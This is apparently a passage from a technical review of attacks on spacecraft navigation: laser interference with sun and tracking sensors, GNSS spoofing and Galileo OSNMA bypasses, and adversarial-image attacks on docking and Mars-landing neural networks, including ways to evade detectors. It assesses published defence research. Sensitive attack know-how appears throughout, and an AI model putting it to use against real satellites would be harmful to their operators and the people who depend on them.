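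Turbulence makes a beam wander and flicker at random, which averages do not reflect. An attacker who only wants to blind a camera can tolerate flicker by using more power, but steering a sensor is harder because a false reading that jumps about looks like a fault. High-power lasers are also hard to control finely. Pulsed lasers, for example, need time to cool and recharge between pulses.

Aiming is another obstacle. A tighter beam delivers more intensity but is harder to hold on a satellite that crosses the sky in minutes. Intensity also varies during the pass as the distance changes. A satellite at an altitude of 500 km is about 900 km away when it is 30° above the horizon, and a far-field beam reaches it with only about 30% of the intensity it would have overhead, before counting the additional loss from the longer path through the atmosphere. The beam also needs a clear line of sight to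 the sensor, and a star tracker usually faces away from the Earth.

Calculations like these can rule out some attacks by setting an upper limit on the light that reaches a sensor, but they cannot predict how the sensor's electronics and software would respond or whether the state estimator would accept the resulting measurement.

### Light from another spacecraft

A laser on a nearby spacecraft avoids the atmosphere and most of the distance, but it has less power and smaller optics. *Fuel as Identity* (2026) analyses one such case, with two satellites that communicate by laser. Each terminal keeps its beam on the other satellite using a sensor that tracks the centre of all the light it detects. A third craft flying within about 9 km of one satellite would be inside the field of view of the other's sensor, so its light could pull that centre towards the craft.

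An error of only 0.14 milliradians (about 0.008°) in the beam's direction leaves the intended satellite with 2% of the peak power, which is close to the weakest signal a terminal of this type has tracked in orbit. The proposed defence is to check that the light arrives within 0.05 milliradians of the direction given by the other satellite's authenticated orbit data and the receiving satellite's own star tracker. *Fuel as Identity* combines errors in attitude, alignment, angle measurement, orbit and timing into an uncertainty of 0.036 milliradians, so the check is feasible if the components perform as specified. This attack would break the link, but any system that points at the centre of a patch of light could have the same weakness.

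### A bench test on a sun sensor

Cyr also tested a real sensor, a custom sun sensor from the University of Michigan's small-satellite programme. It has three light detectors set at slight angles to one another and finds the Sun by comparing their outputs. A powerful flashlight directly in front of the sensor simulated the Sun, and blue, green and red lasers shone on the sensor in turn from 10° to the side.

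The lasers changed the detectors' outputs, and green light had by far the greatest effect, but large changes took a lot of light. Cyr concluded that an attacker would need an intensity comparable to sunlight when the Sun was shining directly on the sensor, and that this would be difficult at the distances found in space. The test measured voltage changes in one sensor at close range. It did not include a control loop, so it did not show a satellite turning the wrong way.

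In a simplified calculation, a sensor adds up all the light that reaches it, and a laser shines at right angles to the Sun. At one tenth the intensity of sunlight, the laser moves the apparent Sun by about 6°. To move it by 45°, the laser must be as intense as sunlight. An error of 6° would ruin precise pointing, but a satellite that only needs to keep its solar panels towards the Sun would lose less than 1% of its power. In the Earth's shadow, there would be no sunlight to reduce the laser's effect, but the satellite can calculate when it is in shadow and ignore any apparent Sun.

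Herman, Pinon Fischer and Mavris (2025) surveyed 128 studies in *Sun sensor calibration algorithms* and reached a similar view of the distance problem. They accept that lasers can mislead simple light detectors but stress that long-range attacks remain difficult because they need intensities close to sunlight. This probably restates Cyr's result and should not count as a second measurement. They also note that few studies have examined digital sun sensors, which locate a spot of sunlight on an image chip. Cyr's finding may not apply to these sensors, because their software would have to handle a second spot of light rather than a change in three voltages.

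In their position paper, Cyr and colleagues argue that designers should account for the threat because lasers are becoming more powerful and easier to buy, and satellites are flying lower. Their warning is compatible with the survey's caution because they do not claim that anyone can carry out such an attack today. There appears to be no published case of anyone using a laser to steer the attitude estimate of a satellite in orbit.

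Steering appeals to attackers mainly because it could go unnoticed, but the light needed to mislead a sun sensor is hard to hide. A perfect 10 cm beam spreads to a radius of about 1.6 m after 500 km, so it would cover many small satellites completely. Solar panels and other light detectors facing the laser would register the extra light, and Cyr suggests using them as an alarm. SatNews' *Critical UK satellites to be defended from laser threats* (2025) reports that the UK is also funding dedicated sensors to identify lasers aimed at military and civilian satellites and assess whether they pose a threat.

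### Why a satellite is harder to spoof than a ship

Counterfeit GNSS signals are a more established threat than false light, at least near the ground. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (Clements, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack. Broadcast spoofing sends the same false signals to every receiver in a wide area. It is cheap and common, but it usually makes a receiver's position or time jump suddenly. Targeted spoofing tracks one receiver and matches the false signals to its motion to pull it gradually off course, which is much harder and therefore rare.

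A ship is an easy target for either kind. It moves slowly, may stay within range for hours, and has an antenna that can receive signals from near the horizon. A satellite's navigation antenna usually points away from the Earth, towards the GNSS satellites above, and greatly weakens signals from below.

Spoofing also becomes harder with distance. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) calculates that a small, low-power transmitter could deceive a receiver in a road vehicle from roughly 91 to 547 m away, but would almost never succeed from beyond 10 km. To produce the same signal strength at 500 km as at 547 m, a transmitter would need more than 800,000 times the power, or an antenna that concentrated the signal by the same factor. A large ground station could make up much of this difference, so distance is a greater obstacle for hobbyists than for states.

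The satellite's speed is harder for an attacker to overcome. Because of the Doppler effect, a receiver measures a higher frequency when it moves towards a transmitter and a lower one when it moves away. For a satellite in low orbit, the shift in a GPS signal sent from the ground can reach about 37 kHz. A broadcast spoofer does not correct for the satellite's motion, so all its false signals have the same large extra shift. The real signals come from different directions and have their own shifts, so the receiver can often keep tracking them separately. To remove the extra shift, an attacker would have to know the satellite's motion precisely and correct for it continuously.

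The attack would also have to work within one short pass. If the receiver loses every usable signal, the satellite can predict its position from a standard orbit model. Clements and colleagues consider this prediction accurate enough for their purposes over short periods. A docking craft could not rely on this prediction, because its thrusters keep changing the orbit.

A hostile spacecraft above the target would remove several of these protections. It could transmit into the upward-facing antenna and, in a similar orbit, stay close much longer than a ground station could. Some satellites also carry GNSS antennas that face the Earth or its edge. Inside GNSS's *Navigating the Noise* describes SeRANIS, a German research mission that will study GNSS signals that have passed through the atmosphere or bounced off the ground. Antennas for this work are more exposed to transmitters below, but this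 endangers navigation only if the navigation software uses their signals.

### False signals sent to a real satellite

Clements and colleagues worked with Spire Global, which operates small satellites, to test whether one satellite could locate a spoofer from a single pass. They used a recording of genuine GPS signals from a rooftop in Austin, Texas. A ground station in Perth, Australia, transmitted it to a Spire satellite overhead on a frequency outside the GNSS bands, to avoid disrupting navigation. The satellite recorded the raw signal for 20 seconds, and the team processed that recording with a software receiver.

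The receiver accepted the false signals and calculated a position about 46 m from the rooftop in Austin, although the transmitter was in Perth and the satellite was in orbit. To achieve this, the team had to set the receiver to assume it was stationary, widen the filters that follow the signals, and switch off a check that would have rejected the result. Some of these changes were necessary because of the unusual frequency.

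The method for locating the transmitter uses the false clock drift that the deception produces. All the false signals share the Doppler shift caused by the satellite's movement relative to the ground station, so the receiver cannot distinguish that shift from an error in its own clock. It therefore calculated a clock drift equivalent to 4,810 m/s, or about 1.4 seconds a day, far more than the clock in any working GNSS receiver would drift.

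The false clock drift contains a record of how the distance to the transmitter was changing. In simplified form, each measurement is:

measured drift = r̂ · v + b + noise

where v is the satellite's velocity, r̂ is the direction from the transmitter to the satellite, and b is a constant error from the transmitter's clock and settings. As the satellite flies past, r̂ changes in a way that depends on where the transmitter is. Software then searches for the location on the ground that best fits the whole series.

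The best-fit location was 68 m from the true one. This was partly luck, because the region that should contain the transmitter 95% of the time extended as far as 6.7 km from the estimate. Much of that uncertainty comes from the spoofer's clock. In the same geometry, a poor oscillator would contribute about 51 km of uncertainty and a very good one about 51 m. A spoofer could therefore hide its location by using a bad clock or by deliberately varying the false clock drift, but either would make its signals easier for victims to detect. In one worst case, a spoofer willing to let half of the affected receivers detect it could shift the estimated location by 8.4 km.

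This experiment is more informative about defence than about attack. It shows that a satellite in low orbit can receive a complete set of false signals from the ground and that a receiver without proper checks will accept them as genuine. However, the signals were on a band that the satellite did not use for navigation, and its own GNSS receiver was never at risk. There also appears to be no published demonstration of false GNSS signals taking over an orbiting satellite's navigation.

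The method works best against broadcast spoofers, which mainly threaten ships and aircraft. An attacker targeting the satellite itself would try to cancel the Doppler shift that reveals the transmitter. The cancellation would be correct only for that satellite, though, so another satellite receiving the signal from a different position might still detect the attack.

### Checking the signal against the predicted orbit

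Chiarello, Guglielmi and colleagues, in *Detection of GNSS spoofing by a receiver in space*, designed three checks for satellites. The first compares the GNSS position with a position predicted from the satellite's orbit. The second compares the strength of each GNSS signal with its expected strength, and the third does the same for the total power received. A fourth test combines the results.

The simulated attack targeted a satellite in low orbit. The false position started at the true position and drifted smoothly away, and the false signals were only slightly stronger than the real ones. The position check became reliable when the error reached about 4,000 m, 70 seconds into the attack. Combining the checks reduced this to about 1,500 m and 42 seconds. Checking signal strength helped only for GNSS satellites whose false signals were about 6 decibels (four times) too strong, and checking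 total power helped little.

The 4,000 m figure follows from the uncertainty of the prediction. The position check calculates:

d = √[(Δx² + Δy² + Δz²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)]

The numerator contains the differences between the measured and predicted coordinates. In the simulation, σ₁, the uncertainty of the GNSS position, was 10 m, and σ₂, the uncertainty of the prediction, was 1,000 m on each axis. If the designer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 checks, the alarm sounds only when d exceeds about 4, which corresponds to an error of about 4 km. A more accurate orbit model would reduce σ₂ and lower the 4 km threshold almost in proportion.

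An error of 1,500 m would matter little to many communications satellites but could be disastrous in close formation flight. A patient attacker could also hold the error just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would cause more false alarms, and even a rate of one per 1,000 checks means a false alarm about every 17 minutes if the check runs once a second. The combined test also lowered this rate, to about one in 10,000. All these results come from one simulated attack, and any burn missing from the prediction would make the check less reliable.

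### Signed navigation messages

Receivers can also check that a message came from a real GNSS satellite. Europe's Galileo system began offering this to civilian users on 24 July 2025 through its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), according to EUSPA's *From Testing to Operations*. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* explains that the service uses spare space in the existing message and adapts a protocol called TESLA.

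With TESLA, Galileo broadcasts a navigation message with a short code calculated from the message and a secret key, then releases the key later. The receiver confirms that the key belongs to a trusted sequence and uses it to recalculate the code. A forger cannot produce the right code before the key is public, and the receiver rejects codes that arrive afterwards. To recognize late codes, the receiver needs its own reasonably accurate clock.

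ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* reports that in outdoor trials in Norway, receivers using OSNMA correctly told genuine Galileo messages from altered ones. But OSNMA does not protect a signal's arrival time. An attacker can record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it slightly late, which changes the apparent distance to the satellite but leaves the signed message intact.

*Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two other gaps. An attacker can manipulate the receiver's time while still passing the time check, and a broken message can temporarily interrupt authentication. Manipulating the time undermines the assumption on which TESLA depends, so a satellite with a good independent clock should be better protected than one that gets its time from GNSS alone.

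Angulo Cosín, Junquera-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS SpAmming*, showed how an attacker might bypass the signed messages. They imitated the identifying code of one chosen Galileo satellite so that a receiver lost the real signal, which did not require forging a believable message. They sent everything by cable to avoid disturbing other users. A receiver starting with no stored information lost the satellite and could not find it again even after the attack stopped. A receiver that was already navigating resisted much better, and the attack succeeded against it only occasionally unless the team added jamming.

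Only some Galileo satellites transmit the authentication data. An attacker who blocked those satellites' signals could make a receiver rely on unsigned signals and then spoof them, though Angulo Cosín and colleagues did not test this second step. They tested their receiver on a laboratory bench. In orbit, the rapidly changing Doppler shift should make a working receiver harder to capture. A satellite would probably be most vulnerable just after a restart, if its receiver had lost its stored orbit and time.

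Galileo's operators plan to close some of these gaps. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* says that future versions of OSNMA will authenticate more Galileo data and the navigation data that GPS satellites broadcast. ESA is helping to prepare a separate Signal Authentication Service, which is meant to make delayed copies easier to detect by protecting the ranging signal itself.

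## Experiments on docking cameras: altered images and the networks that read them

False light and false radio signals deceive a sensor, but an adversarial perturbation can mislead a docking network even when the camera has taken a good picture. Researchers have tested this on the ground, mostly with computer-generated images. The most detailed study is *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (Wang, Aouf and colleagues, 2025). The ESA-funded team attacked the pose network of a simulated chaser, then built a detector for the attack.

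### The fast gradient sign method

To train a network, software measures its error on an example, works out how the error would change if each internal weight were slightly larger or smaller, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, applies the same calculation to the image. It keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase the error:

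x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, θ is the network's weights, y is the true pose, and L is the loss, or error. For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets how much each pixel's brightness changes.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.40 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the loss rises by 0.00002 per unit of extra brightness. The slope is positive, so with ε = 0.05 the method raises the pixel to 0.45. If the slope were −0.00002, the method would lower the pixel to 0.35. Either change raises the loss by only 0.000001.

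The effect comes from the number of pixels. Wang and colleagues' images are 744 by 480 pixels in three colours, or more than a million values. If every value had a slope of that size, the tiny increases in loss would add up to about 1. Random noise of the same strength would raise the loss at some pixels and lower it at others, so the total change would typically be about a thousand times smaller. Real networks do not respond linearly, but this calculation shows why a pattern fitted to the network can do far more harm than ordinary camera noise.

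FGSM makes the network's pose estimate less accurate but doesn't let an attacker control the error, for example to move the target's apparent position 3 m to the left. The attacker also needs the network's weights and a good idea of the true pose, both of which the researchers had.

### A simulated approach to Jason-1

The team used the 3D modelling program Blender to render Jason-1, an ocean-monitoring satellite, as a chaser's camera would see it. They simulated 13 approaches of 2,500 images each, starting 60 m from the target and ending at 10 m. They trained a convolutional network, a type that scans images for local features such as edges, on 80% of the images. On the other 20%, its mean error was 0.49 m in position and 0.68° in attitude.

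Those figures may overstate performance. With 2,500 images spread over 50 m, neighbouring images are about 2 cm apart. Unless the team held out whole approaches for testing, most test images had near-copies in the training set.

A simple guidance program then used the network's estimates to move the camera from 60 m to 10 m from the target, with a tolerance of 1 m. The attack began at one of six distances and altered 5, 10, 15 or 20 images in a row, giving 24 combinations at each strength. Wang and colleagues list the outcome of every run, and the table shows the totals. The last two columns cover the detector, which the team tested separately.

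| Strength (ε) | Change to each pixel, out of 255 levels | Runs that missed the goal, out of 24 | Detector accuracy, simulated images | Detector accuracy, laboratory photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 128 | 13 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 77 | 13 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 26 | 2 | 99.97% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 13 | 10 | 99.99% | 98.44% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0 | 97.67% | 90.44% |

The chaser missed its goal in 38 of 120 runs. Longer attacks caused many more misses: altering 5 images caused 1 miss in 30 runs, and altering 20 caused 19. Later attacks also caused more misses, with 11 in 20 runs when the attack began at 10 m and 2 when it began at 60 m. After an early attack, the guidance program can still use clean images to recover. At 10 m the camera has already reached its goal, so the attack only has to push it away.

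A miss in this test means only that the camera failed to reach a waypoint 10 m from the satellite. No run simulated contact or a collision.

The attack is also easier to see at higher values of ε. At ε = 0.01 each pixel changes by about 3 levels out of 255, which a person would probably overlook. At 0.3 or 0.5 coarse speckle would fill the picture, most obviously against black space. Even if nobody is watching during an autonomous approach, simple software could detect that the sky was no longer black. The results at 0.05 and 0.01 are therefore the most relevant to a hidden attack, and the number of misses fell from 10 at 0.05 to none at 0.01.

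### Why a weaker attack did better

The attack at ε = 0.05 caused 10 misses, while one twice as strong caused only 2. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. But the runs repeat the same basic approach, so chance would produce such a gap more often than that. The team reports only one outcome for each combination and does not discuss the drop in misses.

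The results at strength 0.1 also look erratic. Altering 20 images worked when the attack began at 40 m or 10 m but failed when it began at 30 m or 20 m. At the other strengths that caused misses, a longer or later attack always did at least as well as a shorter or earlier one.

One possible cause is that FGSM measures the slope of the error only at the original image. A short step in that direction may increase the error, while a longer one may pass a peak, after which the error falls again. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the network's average error on the test images rose with ε.

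Gradients can also be a poor guide to pose errors. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) tested a system that helps aircraft land by locating the corners of the runway. Gradient-based attacks on it often did worse than trying changes at random. However, those attacks adjusted only the camera's rotation and the image's contrast, whereas FGSM changes a million values separately.

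The direction of the error may matter more than its size. At each step, the guidance rule that Wang and colleagues print subtracts 1 m from the estimated distance, or the remaining distance to the goal if that is less than 1 m, and the result becomes the camera's actual new position. If the camera is 40 m away and the network estimates 45 m, the camera jumps back to 44 m. If the network estimates 8 m, the remaining distance to the 10 m goal is −2 m, so the rule puts the camera exactly at its goal. As printed, the rule therefore defeats an attack that makes the target look much too close. The team's software may have differed from the printed equation, but under any rule of this kind, some large errors are harmless even though some smaller ones are harmful.

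Unlike the simulated camera, a real chaser has mass and cannot jump 4 m between images, and its state estimator would dampen or reject a sudden jump. Both would weaken an attack on a few images. However, if a false estimate makes a real chaser fire its thrusters, it keeps the unwanted velocity after the attack stops and has to use fuel to remove it.

The number of altered images also does not translate directly to real flight. The simulated camera moved at up to 1 m per second and up to 1 m per step, so 20 altered images represent about 20 seconds of flight. A camera taking 30 images a second would produce 600 in that time, and an attacker might have to alter most of them.

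### Detecting altered images from the network's reasons

The team's detector does not look for speckle in the picture. It examines how the pose network reached its answer, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each member contributed. Applied to a network, the method divides the answer among the features behind it:

φᵢ = average, over every order of adding the features, of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

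Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, S is the set of features already added, and v is the network's output with only those features present. Suppose the network's usual output is 35 m. Feature A alone changes it to 30 m, feature B alone to 33 m, and both together to 24 m. A lowers the output by 5 m if added first and by 9 m if added second, so its Shapley value is the average, −7 m. B's is −4 m by the same reasoning, and the two values add up to the full change of −11 m.

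Calculating each feature's exact contribution becomes impossible with many features, so the team used an approximation called DeepSHAP. They defined the network's usual output with 1,000 ordinary training images, and applied DeepSHAP to 1,000 summary values near the end of the network instead of the million values in the image. The network has nine outputs, three for position and six that encode attitude, which gives 9,000 contributions per image. An altered image might produce a believable pose for unusual reasons, which would show up in the contributions.

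A second network, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, reads the contributions and classifies the image as clean or altered. An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. In the paper, the sequence consists of the nine outputs for a single image, although engineers often use LSTMs on video and a university news article by Quadir describes this one as comparing successive images. Because the detector examines each image separately, it does not check for an obvious sign of alteration, a target that appears to jump several metres from one image to the next.

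The team trained the detector on 15,000 clean examples and 15,000 altered ones, with 3,000 at each of the five strengths. They then tested it on three new simulated approaches and in a laboratory with a one-ninth-scale model of Jason-1. A robot arm moved the camera towards the model, and the camera took 2,250 photographs. The team trained new versions of both networks on simulated pictures of the model before running them on the photographs, so the laboratory test shows that a detector trained in simulation can work with a real camera.

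### What the accuracy figures mean

Wang and colleagues report that their detector's accuracy averages 99.21% on simulated images and 96.29% in the laboratory. Their individual results average higher, at 99.52% and 97.78%. The reported averages exactly match those for the three least visible attack strengths alone. Leaving out the two most visible would be sensible, and it makes the detector look slightly worse, but the paper does not mention it.

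At 96.29% accuracy, a camera taking 30 pictures a second would produce about one wrong answer every second, or 56 during a 50-second approach. If these were all false alarms, a chaser that stopped for each one would never arrive. Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every nine minutes, if errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 4%. It would delay the response to a real attack by only a tenth of a second. But neighbouring images look alike, so errors would probably come in runs and the improvement would be smaller.

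Most of the laboratory errors were probably missed attacks. The accuracy figure counts both missed attacks and false alarms, but the clean images are the same at every attack strength. The detector made no errors at the three highest strengths, so it raised no false alarms in those runs. The drop to 90.44% at the faintest strength must therefore come mainly from altered images that the detector accepted.

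The test also contained far more attacks than a real mission would. In the laboratory, an attack had a 20% chance of starting and then lasted for the next 10 images. If that chance applied to each clean image, about 70% of all images were altered, so a detector that flagged every image would have scored about 70%. On the same assumption, the detector missed about 13% of the altered images at the faintest attack strength.

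On a real mission nearly every image would be clean, so the false alarm rate would matter most, and this test was too small to measure it well. The three perfect runs covered perhaps 1,400 different clean photographs. Zero errors in 1,400 is consistent with a true rate of 2 per 1,000, which would mean a false alarm about every 17 seconds at 30 images a second.

### How much the laboratory adds

The laboratory test used real photographs, but the team added the FGSM changes by computer after the camera had taken them. They also replaced the background with black, which removed reflections and clutter. They did not use the photographs to steer anything, so there is no laboratory equivalent of the 120 simulated approaches.

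The attack shifted the position estimates substantially, and the faintest attacks had more effect than in simulation. Attitude errors stayed below about 1° at every strength. This is weak evidence that attitude is hard to attack, because the model did not rotate and the camera only moved forwards, so a network that gave almost the same attitude every time would have scored well. The simulations are better evidence, and in them the attitude error rose sharply at the highest strengths.

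Even without an attack, the network had trouble with the photographs. ESA's project summary, *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), gives a mean position error of about 1.43 m in the laboratory, nearly three times the simulated figure. That error is larger than the 1 m tolerance in the simulated approach, so a chaser using this network might miss the goal.

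Other work suggests that a network's uncertainty estimates may not reveal such errors. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained a deliberately simple pose network on the simulated images in SPEED+ and set error margins wide enough to contain the true answer 90% of the time. On photographs taken under a lamp imitating direct sunlight, the same margins contained only 9% to 15% of the rotation errors, and under softer light they contained 21% to 38%. The network was far less accurate than the best ones, such as Church and Nikolian's, so the numbers would differ for a flight system. Still, a designer who expects a network's uncertainty to rise on misleading images would need to test that on real photographs.

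The detector has a similar problem because it learned what clean images look like mostly from simulation. Harsh sunlight, like an attack, might change how the pose network arrives at its answers. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the detector can tell unfamiliar lighting from an attack.

### An attacker who knows about the detector

To attack a real chaser this way, someone would need a copy of the pose network and a way to alter images before they reach it. The most plausible case is a compromised camera that can alter its own images but cannot command the craft. The camera's processor would have to run the pose network forwards and backwards for every image, and small components may not have the power for that.

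The detector was trained on FGSM images at five strengths and tested on the same attack at the same strengths. Its high accuracy shows that FGSM leaves a recognisable trace in this network, but not that other attacks leave the same trace.

An attacker who knew the detector could look for images that fool both networks. Instead of maximising the pose error alone, the attacker would maximise:

pose error − λ × detector's alarm score

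A larger λ puts more weight on staying hidden. Calculating gradients through the Shapley values would be awkward, but an attacker could train a simpler network to imitate the detector and use its gradients instead. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detectors of altered images with attacks designed around the defence. Those detectors protected image classifiers, and nobody appears to have tried such attacks on this one. This detector would probably fail against an attacker with full knowledge of both networks, although having to fool it might limit the size of the pose error the attacker could cause.

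The detector missed the most at an attack strength of ε = 0.01, but every simulated run still reached its goal. At 0.05, the attack made 10 runs miss their goal, but the detector caught nearly all of it. Wang and colleagues tested no strengths in between, and an attack at 0.02 or 0.03 might be both harmful and hard to detect.

If the chaser discards every image that sets off the alarm, an attacker can blind it by making all its images suspicious, which turns a spoofing attack into jamming. That is usually the safer outcome, since a chaser 60 m away can stop or retreat, but it still prevents the docking, which would satisfy some attackers. The team leaves how to correct the pose after an alarm to future work.

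The defence also requires extra computation. Using 1,000 summary values instead of a million pixel values makes the Shapley calculation much faster. The team suggests that it could run fast enough on board, but gives no timings on flight-like hardware.

### Stronger attacks and sturdier networks

Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues compared three kinds of attack on spacecraft pose estimation in *Resilient Machine Learning in Space Systems* (2022), although Wang and colleagues describe their own later study as the first to examine such attacks on this task.

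Khadka and colleagues' first method was an iterative version of FGSM, which takes many small steps and measures the slope again after each one. The second, AdvGAN, trains another neural network to produce the changes. The third, which worked best, uses optimisation to search for a small change that does what the attacker wants. They also considered existing defences and concluded that the pose network remained vulnerable.

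This result suggests that the single-step attack in the Jason-1 study understates what a well-informed attacker could do. An iterative attack should be less likely to overshoot, so it might also remove the strange dip at ε = 0.1. But the most powerful method may not be the most practical, because a compromised camera has only a fraction of a second to alter each image, which may be too short for a long search. AdvGAN does most of its computation in advance and could then alter each image in a single pass, which might suit an attacker better even though it produced weaker attacks.

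One possible defence is to redesign the pose network. Khalil, Wang and Aouf (2026), in *Hybrid deep learning based monocular pose estimation for autonomous space docking operations*, give the threat of attack as one reason to move away from networks that output the pose directly. Their system instead passes marked points to a geometric solver. The solver uses RANSAC, a method that tries many small groups of points and discards points that are inconsistent with the rest.

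RANSAC would probably reject both points if an attack moved two out of eleven, but the solver would accept all of them if they moved as though the target had turned, because they would still agree with one another. Moving every point consistently should be harder than just increasing the error, so the design may well help, but Khalil and colleagues list no test against attacks among the paper's contributions. Theau and Ducoffe found that a system with the same two stages could make large position errors after changes in rotation and contrast, so a geometric solver does not guarantee safety.

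### A pattern on the target

An attacker who controls the target but has no access to the chaser would need to put the misleading pattern on the target. No one appears to have published a test of a painted or printed pattern on a spacecraft.

ESA reports that the Jason-1 team projected an FGSM pattern onto their physical model and photographed it. The detector was right 80% of the time, compared with 96.29% when the team altered the photographs digitally. ESA suggests that lighting and the camera's own image processing may explain the difference. ESA's summary does not give the pattern's effect on the estimated pose, so the test does not show whether a projected pattern can mislead a chaser. A projector would also need to be very bright for its pattern to be visible in sunlight.

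Ground-based research gives some reason to take attacks with printed patterns seriously. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) extended such attacks from networks that name objects to networks that estimate distance, a task closer to a docking camera's. Wang and colleagues also cite Nemcovsky and others, who used fixed patterns to increase the errors of a system that tracks a camera's own motion.

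Overhead pictures of cars offer another comparison, because the camera is far away and the light changes. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) describes an early outdoor test in which researchers printed patterns for cars and photographed them from a drone and the balcony of a tall building. One design surrounded the car, so a driver could park inside it.

Later results show that the pattern that works best in a computer test may not work best outdoors. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared a pattern on a car's roof with strips on the ground around it. In the computer test, the strips worked best, reducing the detector's confidence by about 86%. Once printed, the roof pattern worked better, reducing confidence by roughly 66% to 80%, which Woo and Lee attribute to its more consistent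 visibility. Adding simulated weather while designing the patterns did not reliably improve them. Woo and Lee had full knowledge of the detector, and their roof pattern was more than a metre long.

A pattern on a spacecraft would face harder conditions. It would have to keep working as the chaser's distance, and often its viewing angle, changed. With the camera settings that the Jason-1 team used to simulate their laboratory model, one pixel covers about 9 cm of a target 60 m away and 1.6 cm at 10 m. Fine detail would disappear at long range, and a coarse pattern might lose its effect close up. Black shadows and overexposed metal would often hide part of the pattern. Satellite surfaces also help control temperature, which limits where an owner can add paint.

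The pattern would also have to interfere with the features that the network relies on. *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer, 2025) describes an image generator trained to draw the features a pose network needs to estimate the pose correctly. For a leading network trained on SPEED+, the generator drew mainly structural edges and features that break the satellite's symmetry, such as antennas and sun sensors. Surface texture seems to matter less, partly because engineers train this network on images with randomised textures, so paint that only adds texture might have little effect.

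False edges, or paint that hides the target's asymmetrical features, might have a greater effect. Church and Nikolian's network confused Tango with its mirror image in a few photographs, and making a target look more symmetrical could make that mistake more common. The target's owner could try this without knowing the network's weights.

If a painted pattern did work, its errors could be harder to filter out than those of an attack on a few images. The pattern stays in place, so the false pose might change smoothly as the chaser approaches and pass a check for sudden jumps. A lidar would still measure the true distance, but a false attitude would be harder to detect from distance measurements alone, especially on a nearly symmetrical target.

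## Simulated attacks on learned guidance and landing

A docking network only estimates where the target is, and other software decides how to respond. A learned policy can also make that decision, and some policies turn camera images directly into thrust commands. These policies have no state estimator to dampen or reject a sudden error from an altered image before it affects thrust. Researchers have tested attacks on such policies only in simulation, and mainly on landers.

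### A Mars lander that steers by camera

Wang and Aouf (2024), in *Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC*, trained a policy to land on Mars using only a camera. Both had also worked on the Jason-1 docking study, and ESA funded the two studies as one project. The landing simulator combines a 3D model of part of Jezero Crater, about 14 by 7 km, with wind and air density from a Martian climate database. At each step, the policy receives the current and previous images and outputs thrust along three axes. The simulator does not model the lander's attitude, so the craft never tilts.

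The images are 24 by 24 pixels. With the simulated lens, one pixel covers about 51 m of ground from an altitude of 1,200 m, 17 m from 400 m and 1.3 m from 30 m. The craft uses three separately trained policies in sequence, switching at 400 m and 30 m. A landing counts as successful if the craft touches down within 5 m of the target at less than 2 m/s. Without an attack, all 300 test landings succeeded.

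The attack used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), as in the docking study, so the attacker needs the policy's weights and a way to alter images on board. The attack began at a random moment in the descent. Wang and Aouf ran 30 landings at each of five attack strengths.

| Change to each pixel, out of 255 levels | Successful landings, out of 30 | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 99.64% |
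| 15 | 1 | 99.76% |
| 10 | 6 | 99.39% |
| 5 | 12 | 98.94% |
| 1 | 30 | 84.0% |

Of the attacked landings, 33% succeeded. The paper reports an average of 48.67%, which does not match the rows in its table. Stronger attacks always did more harm, which makes the trend easier to trust than in the docking study, where stronger attacks sometimes did less harm.

A change of 5 levels is hard to see, yet it made 18 of 30 landings fail. A change of 1 level caused no failures in 30 landings, but that is too few to rule out a true failure rate of up to about 10%. As in the docking study, an untested strength between these two might be harmful and hard to detect.

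A gentle touchdown 6 m from the target and a high-speed impact both count as failures, so the failure counts do not show how badly the landings went. FGSM needs a correct answer to push the output away from, but a landing policy has no single correct thrust, and Wang and Aouf do not define one. A common substitute is the thrust the policy would have commanded for the clean image. Using this substitute makes the lander behave unusually but does not steer it towards any particular rock.

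It is also unclear how long the attacks lasted. Wang and Aouf write that each one continued for 30 time steps or until touchdown. ESA's project summary describes the same pattern of landing results, but for attacks that always continued until touchdown. If ESA's account is right, the lander never got clean images to help it recover, and a shorter attack might do less harm.

### An alarm with nothing else to steer by

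The detector is a smaller version of the one for docking and uses Shapley values to judge how the policy reached each command. ESA's summary compares it with a second detector built on a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of its input to every other part. When attacks continued until touchdown, the first detector was right 96.06% of the time and the transformer-based one 97.89%.

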